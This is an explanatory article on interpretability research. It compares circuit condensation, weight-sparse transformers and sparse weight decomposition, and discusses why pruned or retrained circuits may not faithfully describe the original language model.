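Language models are usually transformers, whose components all read from and write to a shared stream of information. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Senthil Kumar treats every head and MLP as a node in a graph, with an edge from each node to every later node that can read its output. The graph for GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges, and the graph for the larger Qwen3-4B has 43,993.

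Testing a circuit takes pairs of prompts. In indirect object identification, a prompt might read "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted version changes the second "John" to a third name, so "Mary" is no longer the obvious answer. Edges inside the circuit carry the signal from the original prompt, and all other edges carry the signal from the corrupted one. The input to a node *r* is then

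$$x_r = \sum_{w} \left[\, z_{wr}\, a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\, \tilde{a}_w \right]$$

where the sum covers every earlier node *w*. Its output is $a_w$ on the original prompt and $\tilde{a}_w$ on the corrupted one, and $z_{wr}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.

Other tests replace the signals from outside the circuit with zeros or with their averages, and this choice can determine the result. Two of Senthil Kumar's circuits for completing Python documentation scored zero when tested with averages. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier findings that such faithfulness scores partly reflect the researcher's choice of method. Researchers who claim that a circuit is faithful therefore need to specify which replacement they used.

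### The condensation loop

Most methods search for a circuit in a model whose weights stay frozen. These searches often return hundreds of edges, too many to check thoroughly. Senthil Kumar's method, circuit condensation, also trains the model so that fewer edges suffice. It looks for

$$\min_{z,\,\theta}\ \|z\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{acc}(z,\theta) \ge \text{acc}_{\text{full}} - 0.05, \qquad \rho(\theta) \le 1.05$$

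Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of edges kept and $\theta$ denotes the newly trained parameters. The first constraint lets accuracy on the behaviour fall by at most five percentage points. The second lets perplexity on other text, a measure of how badly the model predicts that text, rise by at most 5%. The ratio $\rho$ is the retrained model's perplexity on that text divided by the original's.

The new parameters belong to a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. In the four runs that Senthil Kumar measured, the adapter had between 0.9% and 1.9% as many parameters as the model. Nobody can check every combination of edges, so the method proceeds in rounds:

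1. **Rank.** Use gradients to estimate how much closing each remaining edge would affect the output.
2. **Cut.** Close the 30% of edges with the lowest scores.
3. **Train.** Adjust the adapter for up to 500 steps so that the reduced network gives the same next-token probabilities as the original model.
4. **Accept or restore.** Test both constraints on held-out data. If the reduced network passes, keep the cut and start another round. If it fails, restore the last accepted state and try a cut half as large, down to 5% of the edges.

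The third step is a form of distillation, with the original model as the teacher. Senthil Kumar chose the original's probabilities as the training target, rather than the correct answers, because an adapter trained on correct answers could learn the task from scratch through the remaining edges.

### How small the circuits become

Senthil Kumar ran the loop on four behaviours in eight models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to about four billion parameters. Each of the 32 combinations was run with three random seeds. The condensed circuit was smaller than the one from the strongest frozen method in 30 of the 32 combinations. It was 8.1 times smaller on average and 316 times smaller in one run.

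The table shows the average reduction for each behaviour. It also gives the model's median accuracy when intact, after removing the condensed circuit, and after removing the same number of random edges.

| Behaviour | Times smaller | Intact | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 17.7 | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 5.1 | 74% | 22% | 62% |
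| Continuing a repeated pattern | 18.2 | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Completing Python documentation | 2.7 | 100% | 0% | 97% |

The first two behaviours have only two possible answers, so 52% is close to chance. Removing the circuit does far more damage than removing random edges, which is good evidence that the retrained model relies on it.

The two exceptions were Qwen3-0.6B on documentation, with 1,877 edges against 798 for the frozen method, and GPT-2 on verbs, with 453 against 240. The perplexity limit often stopped the pruning early on these two behaviours. When Senthil Kumar ran the same loop without training, the circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 combinations, by an average factor of 7.4. The reduction therefore comes mainly from changing the model rather than from a better search.

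In a small circuit, it is possible to test every subset of edges. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, and a computer can test them all. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits and found that 11 contained no smaller subset that worked. Seven of the other eight had one to three unnecessary edges, and the eighth had 12 edges when three were enough. The smallest comparable frozen circuit had 68 edges and so about $3 \times 10^{20}$ subsets, which is too many to test.

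But the edges rarely act independently. Senthil Kumar tested pairs of edges in 48 runs, and every circuit contained at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two edges' separate effects. Studying each edge alone is therefore not enough to understand even a three-edge circuit.

The circuits for indirect object identification can be compared with a known mechanism, because in 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand what 26 of GPT-2's attention heads do in this task. The frozen method's circuit contained 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 and 36 with no known role. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them with known roles. It is easier to study but leaves out nine heads that Wang's team identified.

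### When training turns the circuit into a surrogate

Comparing the two circuits' sizes is not quite fair, because the frozen method's circuit is part of the original model and the condensed circuit is part of a retrained one. Suppose the original output is the average of the signals from components A and B, which are always equal. The loop cuts B, which halves the output, and the adapter then doubles A's weight. The retrained model gives the original output for every prompt using only A.

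Someone who studies the condensed circuit will conclude that A alone produces the output, and will expect the output to disappear if A fails. In the original model, the output would only halve. The circuit has become a surrogate, because it reproduces the original's outputs through a different mechanism. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that matching the output distribution does not constrain the circuit's internals.

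The training procedure also affects which circuit emerges. In one control, Senthil Kumar trained the adapter and selected the edges at the same time, instead of in rounds. This produced no valid circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations. But for indirect object identification in GPT-2, it found a five-edge circuit that met the same accuracy and perplexity limits as the loop's 58-edge circuit. At most one of these circuits can be the complete method GPT-2 used before training, and possibly neither is.

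### Checks against the original model

Senthil Kumar found that on unseen prompts, the condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original models in a median 96.5% of cases. The median Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities was 0.215. Assuming natural logarithms, that is the divergence when a circuit gives 81% probability to a token that the original gives 100%. For GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the divergence was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for the frozen circuit of similar accuracy. The condensed circuits reproduce the original outputs well, but they were trained to do that, so these figures can't show whether they compute the outputs in the same way.

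A median 100% of the condensed circuits' edges were also in the frozen method's circuits, compared with 8% for a random set of edges. Condensation therefore concentrates on connections that already seemed important in the original model. Some of this overlap results from the methods' design, because both rank edges the same way and the loop starts from the original weights. Senthil Kumar concedes that the edges may also do something different after training.

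The condensed circuits could also predict the original model's mistakes. Senthil Kumar ranked prompts by how narrowly the circuit preferred its answer, and measured how well this ranking separated the original's errors from its correct answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the median was 0.894 for condensed circuits, against 0.645 for frozen circuits cut to the same size. Frozen circuits at their full size scored 0.981. The condensed circuits' result is useful for warning of likely errors, but it is weaker evidence about mechanism, because only these circuits had been trained to copy the original's probabilities, including the wrong ones.

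Only one check tested the mechanism directly. According to Wang's team, one group of GPT-2's heads steers the model away from the repeated name, and another group copies the remaining name to the output. Senthil Kumar swapped in the first group's signal from a different prompt and checked whether the answer flipped, as the published account predicts. The answer flipped in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the frozen circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified GPT-2.

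The condensed circuit follows the published algorithm most closely, but it is meant to explain GPT-2, which follows that algorithm much less reliably. If the tests used the same prompts, the condensed circuit and GPT-2 must have responded differently to more than a quarter of them. Other parts of GPT-2 probably contribute to the behaviour, as component B did in the example, and the condensed circuit no longer includes them. Cutting edges may explain part of the gap even without training, since the frozen circuit also flipped more often than the full model.

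The checks support using a condensed circuit to predict the original model's answers and to decide which heads to investigate. They don't show that the circuit describes how the original works, so the paper's claim that it "describes the model we started from" is too strong. The paper is more careful in its list of limitations, where it says that the circuit describes the adapted model.

A developer could avoid this problem by deploying the retrained model in place of the original. The circuit would then belong to the model that makes the decisions. However, the retrained model loses some general ability. Perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst cases. The perplexity limit in the loop didn't prevent this because it used different texts.

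### Models that are sparse from the start

If a model is trained to be simple from the start, there is also no earlier version to misdescribe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers this way on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each neuron had few connections.

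They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything outside it with average values. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. Each node is a single neuron or channel, a much smaller unit than an attention head. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes these connections as sufficient and necessary for the task.

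Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and the full sparse model did make that mistake. Correctly predicting a new failure is stronger evidence of understanding than matching familiar outputs. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests a similar mechanism but doesn't prove it.

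*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that people can explain many of the non-zero weights in such models individually, which isn't true of dense models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to replace the most capable ones.

### Linking a sparse model to an existing one

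Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond internally, using translators called bridges before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

The training has several aims besides predicting text. The bridges must translate activations accurately in both directions. Either model must also be able to take over from the other at any layer and finish with nearly the same output. Gao and colleagues trained only on runs with one switch between models, because there are too many possible combinations of layers to train on them all.

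Gao and colleagues tested the link by changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

A bridged model is still a second model trained to imitate the first. It has to match the dense model at many points, not just at the end, which limits how differently it can compute the output. But two layers can turn the same input into the same output by different steps, and the bridges don't compare what happens inside a layer. To rely on the link between the two models, a developer would need full white-box access, a new sparse model for every dense one, and evidence from many more than two interventions. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing power by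 covering only a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second network. They approximate a weight matrix *W* by the product of two sparse matrices, *A* and *B*, chosen to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\, \| hW - hAB \|^2$$

where *h* is a typical input to that matrix in the original model. Each step between *A* and *B* then has only a few connections, and researchers can switch it on or off separately. When they replaced a single matrix, this preserved the original's behaviour as well as trained replacements did, with less than 1% of the data. It also worked on a model with 27 billion parameters.

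The product is close but not equal to the original matrix. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, the errors could build up, so they trained the remaining weights to predict text. This training brings back some of the risk that the replacement works differently from the original. They also measured each circuit against the replacement model, so a good circuit score alone doesn't mean the circuit is faithful to the original.

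### Pruning without training can mislead too

A circuit can be an inaccurate description of a model even if the model's weights haven't changed. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated OpenAI's main results with models trained on simple stories, then compared the pruned circuits with the full models.

In one task, a model must choose "him" or "her" to complete a sentence in which one person was at the store and a second person urged the first. The pronoun should match the first person's gender. Drori pruned the model using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can choose the right pronoun on these prompts by using the first person's name, or by using the second person's name and choosing the opposite gender.

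The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied only on the second method. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero in these cases. They had passed the pruning test with a shortcut that the full model didn't depend on. Some nodes also changed roles. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

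Drori mostly replaced signals from outside the circuit with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than using averages, but suspects that averages might have been more faithful. The results cast doubt on the pruning method, not on sparse training. They are also a reason for caution about condensation, because Senthil Kumar's test prompts came from the same templates as the training prompts, so a shortcut could work on both. On harder prompts for indirect object identification, the retrained models got worse in three of the four model families.

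### Why several circuits pass the same test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which several circuits explain the same behaviour. An input *X* is 0 or 1, two components *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If we set *B* to 0, the output still equals *X*, so *A* alone passes as a circuit. So does *B* alone, and so do the two together. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify a unique one, because *A* and *B* are equally small and interchangeable.

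*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. In this example, the accurate conclusion would be that either pathway is enough, so a method that returns only *A* has picked one of several answers arbitrarily.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit, which nobody can do for a large model. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was 1. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

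In language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) penalised overlap during the search and found faithful circuits with little in common. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that swapping the examples of a concept for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Senthil Kumar's circuits were fairly stable across random seeds: a median of 89% to 95% of the smaller circuit's edges also appeared in the larger one. The loop therefore tends to find the same circuit, but another method might consistently find a different one.

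### Null comparisons and interventions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper recommends testing analyses of neural networks in an equivalent way, by running them on a system that can't contain the mechanism they look for, such as a copy of the network with random weights, and seeing whether they find it anyway.

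The comparison gives a simple statistical test. If *k* of *B* randomised networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

so 20 randomised networks are enough to get below 0.05. One test used BERT, an older language model, and trained simple classifiers to tell from its internal activity whether a film review was positive. They beat random guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on randomised copies of BERT. Much of the information was apparently available from the words themselves.

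Drori ran a different null comparison by pruning for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real pronoun task needed only about 10. It is reassuring that the real task needed fewer nodes, but a 30-node circuit for some other behaviour would be weak evidence that the original model used that circuit.

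Condensation needs this comparison even more, because its adapter can create new behaviour. Senthil Kumar showed that the adapter can't perform the tasks when every edge is closed. Replacing the heads that feed the output with others from the same layers also reduced 30 of 32 circuits to chance performance. These controls show that the chosen edges matter in the retrained model. But they only involve behaviours the original model already had, so they don't show how small a circuit the loop could produce for a behaviour the model lacked.

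A null comparison can expose a circuit that the method would have found anyway, but it can't distinguish between *A* and *B*, as an intervention can. If we force *A* to 1 while the input is 0, the full system outputs 1 but the circuit containing only *B* predicts 0, which rules that circuit out. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out the circuit containing only *A* in the same way, leaving the circuit with both.

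Choosing which interventions to try is harder in a large model, but one is obvious for GPT-2. Some of the heads that Wang's team identified are backups, which mostly take over when the main name-copying heads stop working. The condensed circuit omits three of the eight backups, so it may wrongly predict what GPT-2 would do if the main heads failed. Researchers could test this by switching off the main heads in both models and comparing the results. They could do the same for each of the circuit's 24 heads. The test would also work for behaviours whose mechanism nobody has worked out, because it requires only the two models.
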